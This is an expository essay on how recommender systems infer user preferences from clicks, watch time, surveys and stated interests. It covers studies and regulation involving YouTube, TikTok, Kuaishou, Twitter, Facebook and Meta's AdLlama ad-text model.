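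Autoplay distorts some measures of taste more than others. If it plays three more episodes of a series after the one a viewer chose, her viewing hours for that series could quadruple. In Zielnicki and colleagues' model, all four episodes count as one play, because the model records at most one title a day. Schaffner and colleagues found no significant change in the time between sessions. This suggests that autoplay affects how long people stay more than how soon they come back, though their study of 76 people could easily have missed a modest effect.

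## YouTube and TikTok: watch time as a measure of interest

Watch time is how long a video plays for a user. YouTube and TikTok both use it to decide what people see next. Its big advantage over likes and comments is that everyone who watches a video produces some. But it also depends partly on how a service is designed, including features like Netflix's autoplay.

### Why YouTube stopped relying on clicks

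YouTube's early recommendations relied heavily on clicks. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System*, Goodrow (2021), a YouTube vice president of engineering, explains why the company changed this, using the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match in 2011. She clicks a video whose title and thumbnail promise footage, but finds someone talking about the match in a bedroom. The next suggestion is another fan talking. By the time she finds the highlights, she has clicked several videos she didn't want, and a system based on clicks counts each of those clicks as a success.

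YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012. If a sports fan watches 20 minutes of highlights and a few seconds of each commentary video, watch time counts in favor of the highlights. Goodrow says views immediately fell by 20%, which YouTube accepted because it believed viewers were getting more value.

The 20% fall in views doesn't show how many disappointing clicks YouTube prevented, because longer videos would also reduce views. If people spent an hour on the site either way, moving from six-minute videos to seven-and-a-half-minute ones would cut views from ten to eight, which is also a 20% fall.

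### Predicting watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system built around the new measure, watch time. One neural network narrows millions of videos to a few hundred that might suit the user, and a second ranks those, mainly by expected watch time per impression.

The ranking network learns from impressions that led to a click and impressions that didn't. Each unclicked impression counts once, while each clicked one counts in proportion to how long the person watched. With these weights, the odds that the network learns are approximately

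odds = Σ Tᵢ / (N − k),

where N is the number of impressions, k is the number of clicks, and Tᵢ is the watch time after click i. Because clicks are rare, N − k is close to N, so the odds are close to the average watch time per impression.

Here are two invented videos with 1,000 impressions each.

| Video | Clicks | Average watch time after a click | Learned odds | Actual seconds per impression |
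| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match highlights | 20 | 300 seconds | 6,000 / 980 = 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Misleading thumbnail | 80 | 30 seconds | 2,400 / 920 = 2.6 | 2.4 |

The misleading video has four times the CTR but less than half the watch time, so the system ranks it lower. When Covington and colleagues gave clicked and unclicked impressions equal weight instead, their measure of error rose by 4.1%. That measure counts mispredicted watch time, so the result shows that weighting clicks by watch time helps predict watch time, but it isn't evidence that watch time is the right thing to predict.

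YouTube's recommendation system had data on thumbs up and down and some survey answers. Covington and colleagues trained it mostly on viewing data because there was vastly more of it, especially for obscure videos that hardly anyone rates. They acknowledge that they rarely observe how satisfied a user was.

### Satisfaction surveys

Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. To distinguish time well spent from time people regret, YouTube asks some users to rate a video they watched from one to five stars. It counts the time as "valued watch time" only if they give the video four or five stars.

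Most people never answer a survey about most of the videos they watch, so YouTube uses the answers it gets to train a model that predicts the rest:

1. For each answered survey, YouTube pairs the rating with what it knows about the user, the video and the viewing.
2. The model learns which of these details go with high ratings.
3. YouTube keeps some of the answers out of the training and checks the model's predictions against them.
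4. The model then predicts a rating for viewings that nobody rated.

If two videos each have 10,000 minutes of watch time, and the model predicts four or five stars for 80% of the minutes on the first and 40% on the second, then the first has 8,000 minutes of valued watch time and the second has 4,000.

The predictions can also help train the recommender. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) trains one network to fill in the missing survey answers and another to choose recommendations. The second network receives a larger reward when the predicted satisfaction is higher.

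People choose whether to answer a survey, which can bias the results. Suppose 20 viewers rate a video and 15 of them (75%) give it at least four stars. If satisfied viewers are three times as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones, only half of all viewers were satisfied. Checking predictions against held-back answers wouldn't reveal this bias, because those answers also come from people who chose to respond.

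The model can also reintroduce watch time when it predicts ratings. If people who finish videos usually rate them highly, the model will predict a high rating from someone who finished a video because it upset her, unless something else in her history lowers the prediction. Surveys still add information that viewing data doesn't contain, because a person who watched a video for 20 minutes can give it one star.

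### When the feed chooses the video

On YouTube's homepage, a user picks from a menu of titles and thumbnails. TikTok's "For You" feed automatically plays one video at a time until the user swipes to the next. *How TikTok Recommends Videos #ForYou* (TikTok, 2020) gives watching a longer video from beginning to end as an example of a strong sign of interest.

A feed that shows one full-screen video at a time, like TikTok's, removes some of the problems with clicks. The video fills the screen, so a user who swipes away after a second has probably noticed it. Videos don't compete for position on a page, and a misleading title has less effect when the video is already playing.

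But the comparison behind the choice has changed. A click on a menu suggests that the user preferred one visible option to others. When she stays with a TikTok video, the alternative is a video she hasn't seen. She stays if

value of continuing > expected value of the next video − effort of swiping.

If a viewer values the rest of a video at 3 and the next video at 5, she will swipe, even if the effort of swiping takes 1 off the value of the next video. If a run of dull videos has lowered her expectations for the next one to 3, she will keep watching. The same person can therefore watch the same video for longer in a worse feed.

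A viewer's reasons for watching matter too. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that someone may finish a video because she enjoys it, because it frightens her, or because she is checking whether it's true. He describes a person who spends two weeks reading and watching everything about an illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing material about the illness. Those two weeks of viewing reflected a real preference, which ended when the results arrived.

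Smith (2021), in the *New York Times* article *How TikTok Reads Your Mind*, reports a simplified scoring formula from an internal TikTok document:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play).

P is a predicted probability, E(playtime) is the expected viewing time, and each V is the weight TikTok gives that behavior. TikTok's current formula may be quite different. But with any formula of this kind, someone has to decide how many seconds of viewing are worth one like, because that can't be determined from the log.

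### Duration bias

Long videos have more seconds to watch, so ranking videos by watch time tends to favor them even when people don't like them much. This is called duration bias. Consider three videos that the same person watches:

| Video | Length | What she does | Watch time | Share watched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking demonstration | 10 minutes | Gives up after a minute | 60 seconds | 10% |
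| Joke | 20 seconds | Watches to the end | 20 seconds | 100% |
| Lecture | 10 minutes | Leaves before the questions | 480 seconds | 80% |

If a viewer spends three times as long on a demonstration she abandons as on a joke she finishes, watch time ranks the demonstration higher. Using the share of each video watched fixes this but favors short videos, so the joke would then rank above a lecture that held her attention for eight minutes. People can also finish a very short video before they've decided whether they like it.

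A third approach compares each viewing with others of videos about the same length. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) developed a version for the Chinese video app Kuaishou in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*. They group videos by length and convert each watch time into a percentile within its group. If 70% of viewings of ten-minute videos last more than a minute, the abandoned demonstration is at the 30th percentile. The joke could rank much higher, depending on how many people finish 20-second videos.

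The model learns to predict these percentiles, then converts each prediction back into seconds before ranking the videos. This makes the predicted seconds more accurate, but a long video can still outrank a short one even when its predicted percentile is low. If the 30th percentile for a ten-minute video is 60 seconds, a prediction at that percentile is higher than any prediction for a 20-second video, unless people replay the short one. More accurate predictions also don't establish whether a platform should maximize seconds watched.

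Favoring videos that people watch for longer may not benefit the platform. Someone with ten minutes to spare could watch one long video or 30 short ones, and total watch time would be the same. Seconds per video are a poor measure of which option she would prefer.

### Kuaishou's randomly inserted videos

Average watch time also depends on who is shown a video, because YouTube and TikTok, like Netflix, recommend videos mainly to people who are likely to watch them. If fans watch a boxing clip for an average of 40 seconds and other people watch for five, its average watch time is 36.5 seconds when 90% of the audience are fans, but only 8.5 seconds with a random audience in which 10% are fans.

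Kuaishou has released data that let researchers check for this. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how, for about two weeks in spring 2022, the app occasionally replaced a recommended video with one picked at random, without telling the user. The random videos came from a pool of 7,583, and 27,285 users saw them about 1.2 million times in all. The log also covers the same users' ordinary viewing and records 12 kinds of response, including viewing time, likes, comments and requests to see less of something.

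Because the random videos were chosen by chance, boxing fans were no more likely than anyone else to get the boxing clip, so researchers can estimate how much different kinds of people watch it. They can also train a recommender on the ordinary log and test it on the random viewings, which include videos that Kuaishou would never have recommended to those users. And since long and short videos went to similar people, researchers can measure how watch time normally rises with length, apart from any tendency of the app to send long videos to keen viewers.

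People are less likely to enjoy videos chosen at random. Random viewings made up less than 0.4% of viewings in the largest version of the log. Each user received about 43 random videos, and each video had about 156 random viewings. That's enough to learn about general patterns, but not much for one video. If viewing times typically vary by about 20 seconds around the average, the estimated average for a single video has a standard error of 1.6 seconds, and estimates for boxing fans alone would be much less precise.

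Inserting videos at random corrects for who sees them, but not for why people keep watching or for how long the videos are. A user who abandons a ten-minute video can still log more seconds than one who finishes a short one. Kuaishou also tailors the rest of the feed to the user, so she may leave a random video sooner than she would if the whole feed were random.

### Testing YouTube's feedback buttons

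Users can remove some of the ambiguity in watch time by telling the platform what they don't want. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in the Mozilla Foundation report *Does This Button Work?*, tested whether this works on YouTube. Their 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos, and the researchers randomly assigned them to groups. Depending on the group, the button pressed "Dislike", pressed "Not interested", selected "Don't recommend channel", removed the video from the user's watch history, or, for the control group, sent YouTube nothing.

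The extension then recorded about 567 million YouTube recommendations from December 2021 to June 2022. Research assistants looked at around 40,000 pairs, each with a rejected video and a later recommendation, and judged whether the two were similar. The researchers used these judgments to train a model that assessed the rest. They compared how often each group received recommendations similar to the videos they had rejected.

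| Feedback sent to YouTube | Reduction in unwanted recommendations, compared with sending nothing |
| --- | --- |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The most effective control still left 57 of every 100 unwanted recommendations in place, and "Not interested" left 89. Removing a video from the watch history worked more than twice as well as clicking "Not interested". This makes sense if YouTube treated viewing as evidence of interest, since deleting the record removes that evidence.

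Random assignment makes the comparison between buttons fairly reliable, but the exact percentages depend on what counts as similar. Volunteers who install a Mozilla extension may also use YouTube differently from most people, and the extension covered only web browsers.

YouTube replied that its controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla's report didn't account for how its systems work. This is a fair objection to part of the method, because someone who rejects a video about guns may dislike the presenter but still be interested in the subject, so recommending a similar video isn't necessarily a failure. But the volunteers had pressed a button labeled "Stop Recommending", and more than a third of those Mozilla surveyed felt that YouTube's controls made no difference.

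Platforms now accept more detailed requests from users. Trattner reports that on 13 October 2026 Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests in their own words. Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals. A user could ask for less celebrity news and then watch the next celebrity video to the end, and Meta would have to decide whether to go by the request or the viewing.

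### The European Commission's findings on TikTok

The European Commission has taken a position on that conflict in its investigation of TikTok, which has been open since February 2024 under the Digital Services Act. This EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks they create (Article 34) and reduce them (Article 35). *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) identifies these two articles as the basis for the Commission's latest findings.

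The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender as features that keep people watching. The Commission argues that a constant supply of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode", and that people can too easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools. It suggests disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and changing the recommender.

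The Commission also criticized TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. A system that measures interest by watch time treats an hour of viewing at 2 a.m. as strong interest, while the Commission treats it as a possible sign of harm.

TikTok called these findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Gizmodo.

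On 6 November 2026, the European Commission published further preliminary findings about which videos TikTok's feed selects. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole" and says it can harm people's mental health when the videos are about, for example, sadness, isolation or body image.

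Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* explains that when someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, the system treats this as interest and recommends more. Pressing "Not interested" may not change the feed, because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than the user's request. The Commission thinks TikTok should rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. StartupCafe's *Fenomenul „rabbit hole” pe TikTok*, which quotes the Commission's press release in Romanian, has the same passage on viewing time.

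A simple version of the scoring formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a user's past viewing adds 8 points to every weight-loss video, and pressing "Not interested" subtracts 5. Those videos still have a 3-point advantage over videos on topics she has never watched. If the penalty fades over the next few weeks and she watches a few more weight-loss videos in the meantime, pressing the button will have had very little effect.

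Officials quoted in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) said that TikTok's "Not interested" option stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. They said they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, and argued that the harm comes from seeing hundreds of them.

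The Commission is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which makes the findings hard for outsiders to evaluate. The officials said they didn't need access to the exact algorithm. Testing without it may be enough to show that the buttons have little effect, as Mozilla did for YouTube without seeing any code. It is harder to show that the videos worsened people's mental health, since people who are already sad may watch more videos about sadness.

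TikTok may have better evidence. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg and described by Martin, TikTok kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose that group at random, comparing it with everyone else would show how well the changes worked.

TikTok denies the November findings as well. In a statement quoted by NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*, it said the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements about its platform and that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

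Both sets of findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and respond, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. A decision against TikTok could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok could avoid a fine by agreeing to changes, as it did in December 2025 to end the part of the investigation on advertising transparency.

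The proposal to stop using viewing time is radical because viewing time is the only response most people give to most videos. Without it, TikTok would have almost no basis for choosing videos for a new user who never likes anything. Likes are also a form of engagement, and a teenager might like the same weight-loss videos she watches. But ignoring viewing time would prevent one anxious evening of viewing from shaping her feed for weeks. TikTok could test the change on a random sample of users and survey them afterwards.

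The Commission's KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, also proposes a narrower rule that would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. A platform could presumably comply by combining viewing time with a signal other than engagement, and how much its recommendations would change depends on the weight given to each.

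### The Los Angeles verdict and Australia's opt-out

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. US law shields platforms from responsibility for what other people post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

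They argued that these features could lead to longer and less intentional use, according to WTOP News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* (2026). If so, some watch time reflects the design rather than interest, but the verdict doesn't establish how much. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July. Meta says teen mental health can't be linked to a single app, while YouTube argued at trial that it isn't a social media platform.

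Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Bill in late November 2026. Under its "My Feed, My Way" rule, platforms will have to let people opt out of personalized recommendations in their default feeds. Gulf News' *Amusing or addictive?* describes the alternative as a feed focused on friends, family and the pages a user follows. The Standard's *Australia parliament backs law imposing massive new fines for big tech* reports that the law takes effect in 12 months and quotes the communications minister, Anika Wells, as saying that it will give Australians "greater control and choice" over what they see.

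It isn't clear how many people will use the option. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, cited by Gulf News, one in five said they would switch off personalized recommendations if they could. The Digital Services Act already gives TikTok's European users that choice, but only 0.2% of them use it, according to a Commission official quoted in 24 Chasa's *Еврокомисията обвини TikTok, че алгоритъмът му действа пристрастяващо на потребителите*.

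The survey and the TikTok figure cover different people, but a hundredfold gap is still striking. Some people may like the idea of a plain feed more than they like using one. Others may not know the setting exists, and we can't infer their tastes from leaving it unchanged, just as we can't infer what a search engine user thinks of a result on a page she never opened.

The default could therefore matter more than the option itself. Brancatisano's *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* reports on a UK campaign by Teach Us Consent, the group that pushed for the Australian change, to make personalized recommendations opt-in. Under that rule, people who never open the settings would get the non-personalized feed, and a count of who had switched would make them seem to prefer it.

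## Twitter and a news service: clicks compared with what users say they want

Asking people about the posts in their own feeds is a more direct way to compare what they say they want with what a platform shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with Twitter users in February 2023, before the site became X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

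### Two timelines for each user

Twitter ranked its main timeline by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Users could switch to a second timeline, which showed tweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American adults from a site that pays people to take part in studies. All of them said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant went through four steps:

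1. She installed a browser extension, which copied the first ten tweets in her engagement-based timeline while covering the page so that she couldn't read them.
2. At the same moment, the researchers downloaded the first ten tweets from her chronological timeline.
3. She went through both sets in one random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether it was political, how angry the author was and how it made her feel.
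4. She also said whether she wanted to see tweets like it when she used Twitter, by answering "yes", "no" or "indifferent".

Participants could repeat this up to four times, and the final data contain 1,730 completed surveys. People choose whom to follow, so the chronological timeline partly reflects their deliberate choices. Comparing it with the engagement-based timeline shows what the algorithm adds to those choices, although Twitter's past recommendations had probably influenced whom people followed.

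### Angrier tweets

An earlier version of the paper, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), gives the averages for each timeline. The last column of the table gives the algorithm's effect in standard deviations, based on how much the chronological timelines varied between users.

| Measure | Chronological | Engagement-based | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Author's anger, all tweets (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
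| Author's anger, political tweets (0 to 4) | 1.13 | 1.44 | +0.75 |
| Share of tweets hostile to the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| User wants such tweets, all tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| User wants such tweets, political tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

Both timelines contained similar numbers of political tweets, but the ones the algorithm selected were angrier. They also made readers feel worse about the other political side.

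Participants wanted most of what they saw in either timeline. Overall, they liked the tweets picked by the algorithm very slightly more than those in the chronological timeline, but they liked its political tweets less. Twitter had found in internal experiments that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based timeline. Judging by time spent, Twitter would have concluded that its ranking was clearly better, but users rated the two timelines almost equally. That is a poor result for the algorithm, since the chronological timeline isn't designed to pick good tweets.

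Twitter may have selected some tweets for reasons other than engagement. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, wrote 1,387 of the tweets in the engagement-based timelines, or about 8%. The next most common account wrote 295. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had changed its code to boost Musk's tweets, which he denied. Milli and colleagues say their data suggest that his tweets were amplified unusually heavily. The audit therefore measures what Twitter's ranking did at the time, which may differ from what a ranking based purely on engagement would do.

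### Ranking tweets by what users said

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third timeline for each participant. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of the 20 or so the participant had rated, choosing at random among ties. They had planned the comparison between the first two timelines in advance, but not this analysis.

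The new timeline was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, and had fewer hostile tweets. This was almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A Democrat would lose many Republican attacks on Democrats but still see Democratic attacks on Republicans, so her feed might become more one-sided.

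A different way of breaking ties reduced this side effect. Ties were common because participants had only three possible answers and often chose "yes", so a participant could easily want 13 tweets when the timeline had room for ten. When the researchers chose the least hostile of the tied tweets instead of choosing at random, the timeline became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. Twitter could also have chosen from far more than the 20 tweets each participant rated. Participants might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents, but half of the tweets they rated came from an algorithm that favored angry ones.

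### Topics people ticked and topics they clicked

Many services ask users to choose topics, rather than asking about individual posts, and use those choices to start personalizing. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared users' stated interests with their clicks in a mobile news app, using logs from January to June 2026. The data include 698 users with both a profile of interests and at least one usable click.

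For 77.22% of these users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. One category received 69% of all clicks, though, so anyone who had ticked it was likely to match. When Park shuffled the lists of interests among users at random, 61.54% still matched, so knowing a person's own interests added about 16 percentage points.

Park also measured how much each person's stated interests overlapped with the three categories she clicked most, or fewer if she had clicked fewer. The measure, called Jaccard overlap, is

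overlap = categories on both lists / different categories on either list.

Suppose a reader ticks politics, sport and technology, but mostly clicks politics, crime and celebrity news. The lists share one of five distinct categories, so the overlap is 1/5, or 0.20. If she clicks politics most, she still counts as a match on the first measure. The median overlap in the study was also 0.20, and the mean was 0.2283, compared with 0.161 for the shuffled lists.

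Overlap can be low even when every click matches a person's interests, so a value of 0.23 doesn't mean 23% of clicks matched. If the reader had ticked nine categories, including all three of her favorites, her overlap would be only 3/9, or 0.33. Rarely using the app also lowers the score. Someone who ticks four categories and clicks only one article, from one of those categories, gets 0.25 even though everything she read matched her interests. More than half of the 698 users had fewer than five clicks in six months. Among the rest, the mean overlap was 0.300.

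Park concludes that stated interests are informative but incomplete. They identify a person's main interest better than they capture the range of things she reads or how her reading changes with the situation. The app may also have contributed to the low overlap, because 65.4% of clicks came through its headline sections and only 14.0% through its category pages, where clicks matched people's profiles somewhat better. Someone who ticked sport and then clicked the crime story at the top of the app may have been responding to its position or to a big news event, without any lasting interest in crime.

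However, the data contain only the current version of each profile. If a user read crime stories for five months and then added crime to her interests, her profile would appear to have matched her clicks all along. Correcting for such changes could weaken the agreement between profiles and clicks.

### Quick and deliberate choices on Facebook

Park counts every click equally, but people put much more thought into some choices than others. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue that quick choices contain more prejudice than deliberate ones, so algorithms trained on quick choices should be more biased. They compared Facebook's News Feed, which ranks posts that people scroll through quickly, with People You May Know, which suggests people to add as friends. Adding a friend is a bigger decision. In a survey of 300 people, users reported deliberating more over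 friend suggestions on all nine measures, such as how carefully they considered the choice.

In their model, the chance that a user clicks a post is

P(click) = exp(u(1 − b)) / (1 + exp(u(1 − b))),

where u is how much she values the post. The bias b is zero for posts from her own group and positive for posts from another group, and it's larger when she chooses quickly. If u is 2, she clicks a post from her own group 88% of the time. With a bias of 0.1, she clicks an equally valuable post from the other group 86% of the time, and with a bias of 0.4, 77%. An algorithm trained on the quick clicks would rank the other group's posts lower, even though she values them just as much. (The formula only works this way for posts with positive utility. If u is negative, the same bias makes a click more likely.)

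Ranking can turn a small difference in clicks into a large difference in what people see. Suppose 20 films are equally appealing, but people choose the ten recommended by members of their own group 18% of the time and the other ten 17% of the time. An algorithm that ranks films by how likely people are to choose them will put all ten of their own group's recommendations first.

To look for bias on Facebook, Agan and colleagues asked 662 American users to share their screens on a video call. The users went through the first 60 posts in their News Feeds and rated those from people on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see). Interviewers recorded the apparent race of each poster. Posts by people of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher than posts by others that the user wanted to see equally. Among 436 users who also looked at friend suggestions, the researchers detected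 no bias in the suggestions, and their 95% confidence interval rules out an advantage of more than about 0.19 places.

A repeat of the study with 200 users in India compared Hindus and Muslims. Posts from the user's own religious group ranked 1.11 places higher in News Feed. The estimated difference for friend suggestions was about 0.2 places, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference of 0.8.

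For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on.

| Posts | Share from the user's own racial group |
| --- | --- |
| The ten she rated highest | 44.7% |
| The first ten in her News Feed | 50.5% |
| The last ten she reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

Users' behavior favored their own group most, followed by the feed and then their ratings. Users could react only to posts Facebook had already chosen, so the measure of their behavior reflects both the users and the algorithm.

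The Facebook comparison is suggestive at best, because the two products differ in more than speed and the interviewers asked different questions about them. For News Feed, they asked how much users wanted to see each post, but for friend suggestions, they asked how familiar each person was. Someone may know a former colleague well without wanting to be his friend on Facebook.

Agan and colleagues tested the effect of speed more directly by asking 981 people to choose films recommended by strangers, whose randomly assigned names suggested their race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes, while others had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds. Participants with 15 minutes were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film recommended by someone from their own group, and those with five minutes were 3.1 points more likely. An algorithm trained on the hurried choices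 ranked such films 2.7 places higher than other films, while one trained on the slower choices ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, supports the theory less well. The men preferred their own group by 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 points with it, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The algorithm trained on the hurried choices was still more biased, by 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the algorithm trained on the unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues explain that averaging over many choices can make a bias easier to detect, but that doesn't explain why the hurried men themselves showed no more bias than the others.

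The Twitter results also complicate the theory. Ranking Facebook posts by people's ratings would reduce the advantage of their own racial or religious group, but ranking Twitter posts by stated preferences showed people less from the other political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly a deliberate preference, which people would express even after careful thought.

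### Could the survey answers be wrong?

Agan and colleagues propose that platforms survey a small sample of users, learn which kinds of posts get more clicks than users' ratings would predict, and correct the ranking accordingly. YouTube's satisfaction surveys have a similar purpose. But surveys help only if the answers reflect what people want better than clicks do. Economists have usually trusted choices more than answers, because answers may not predict behavior and people may say what they think researchers want to hear.

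Participants may have given answers that made them look good, which could explain part of the Twitter result on political tweets. The algorithm picked more hostile tweets, and participants may have rejected some of them to seem civil. But people who wanted to seem civil would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents too, and those attacks remained when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by the answers. A wish to look good also can't explain why the algorithm's tweets were angrier, because that result doesn't depend on what participants said they wanted. Results based on the language model GPT-4's judgments of the tweets were broadly similar.

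Self-flattering answers are a more serious problem for the Facebook study, since users rated posts while an interviewer watched. If they exaggerated their interest in posts by people of other races, the feed would look biased even if it matched their real wishes. Agan and colleagues reply that users didn't know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 they asked guessed. They add that hiding a bias would have required users to keep a running tally of their ratings for each group. But users could have hidden it without a tally, by rating each post from someone of another race a little higher. The lack of bias in friend suggestions doesn't rule out exaggeration either, because people have less reason to exaggerate how familiar someone is. The film experiments avoid the problem by comparing choices with other choices, but only the first of them found more bias when people hurried.

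Vague categories probably explain much of the low overlap between what the news app's users said they wanted and what they clicked. Ticking "sport" doesn't show whether a person wants one article a month or ten a day, or whether she means football or chess. Since many users also had only a few clicks, the overlap could be low even if everyone answered honestly and read exactly what they wanted. The Twitter survey asked about particular tweets, so it mostly avoids this problem, though "tweets like this" could refer to the author, the subject or the tone. It also asked about one tweet at a time, and someone who wants to see each of ten similar jokes may not want a feed made up entirely of them.

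People may also know themselves poorly, or get tired and answer carelessly. The Twitter survey took about 30 minutes and asked at least ten questions about each tweet. Careless answers would make the two timelines look more alike, which might explain why participants' overall preference for the algorithm's tweets was so small. But random mistakes wouldn't produce a consistent preference for the chronological timeline's political tweets. That would require a systematic error, such as participants underestimating how much they enjoy political arguments.

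A newer study of X suggests that people's answers agree with some of their behavior and conflict with the rest. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 American users in autumn 2024 about their values, such as tradition and caring for others. The researchers used a language model to label the values each post expressed. They compared these with the users' stated values using rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

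| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Posts from the accounts people followed also matched their stated values, with a correlation of 0.30. If the answers were mostly noise, they wouldn't agree this well with what people followed, liked and reposted. Replies were the exception, perhaps because people often reply to posts they disagree with. Only 6.8% of the recorded interactions were replies, but code Twitter released in 2023 could count a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If each reply counted 27 times as much as any other interaction, replies would make up about two-thirds of the weighted total. X could therefore be showing people posts they dislike because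 it gives so much weight to replies.

Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch, and the data on individual behavior include only 961 interactions by 149 people. Reposts are also public, so people may use them to make a good impression, much as they might in a survey.

Returning to a service is harder to fake than a survey answer. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts on seven major platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. If the answers were only polite and uninformative, using them shouldn't improve retention. But returning, like clicking, is behavior, and people can return out of habit to a feed they would rather use less.

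## Meta's AdLlama: training a language model on ad clicks

Recommender systems choose among existing posts, films and ads. Meta has also used click logs to train a language model (a program that generates text) to write new ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, AdLlama, and a large trial of it. All five researchers are current or former Meta employees.

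AdLlama works inside a tool called Text Generation. An advertiser types some ad text, and the tool suggests variations that the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. Meta trained the tool's first model, released in November 2023, to imitate ads that a larger language model had rewritten, following instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". Meta also trained a second version on rewrites by human contractors, but used no click data for either version.

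### Turning ad logs into preferences

Meta already had a suitable log. Before Text Generation existed, advertisers could submit several human-written versions of an ad's text, and Facebook would try them out with the same image, title and targeting. Jiang and colleagues paired these versions and labeled the text with the higher CTR as preferred. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions, which gave them about 7 million pairs.

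Pairing removes many irrelevant differences. A restaurant's ad may get more clicks than a real estate agent's regardless of wording, but two texts for the same restaurant ad differ only in wording. The researchers also trained a model to predict each text's CTR directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts than the model trained on pairs.

The pairs record which text had the higher CTR but not by how much, so a CTR of 3.01% against 3.00% counts the same as 3.01% against 1%.

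### The reward model

Jiang and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model, which scores outputs so that another model can learn from the scores. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that text 1 beats text 2 is

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

This is the logit formula with two options and the reward, r, in place of utility. As before, only the difference between the scores matters. If the texts score 0.5 and 0.2, text 1 should win about 57% of the time.

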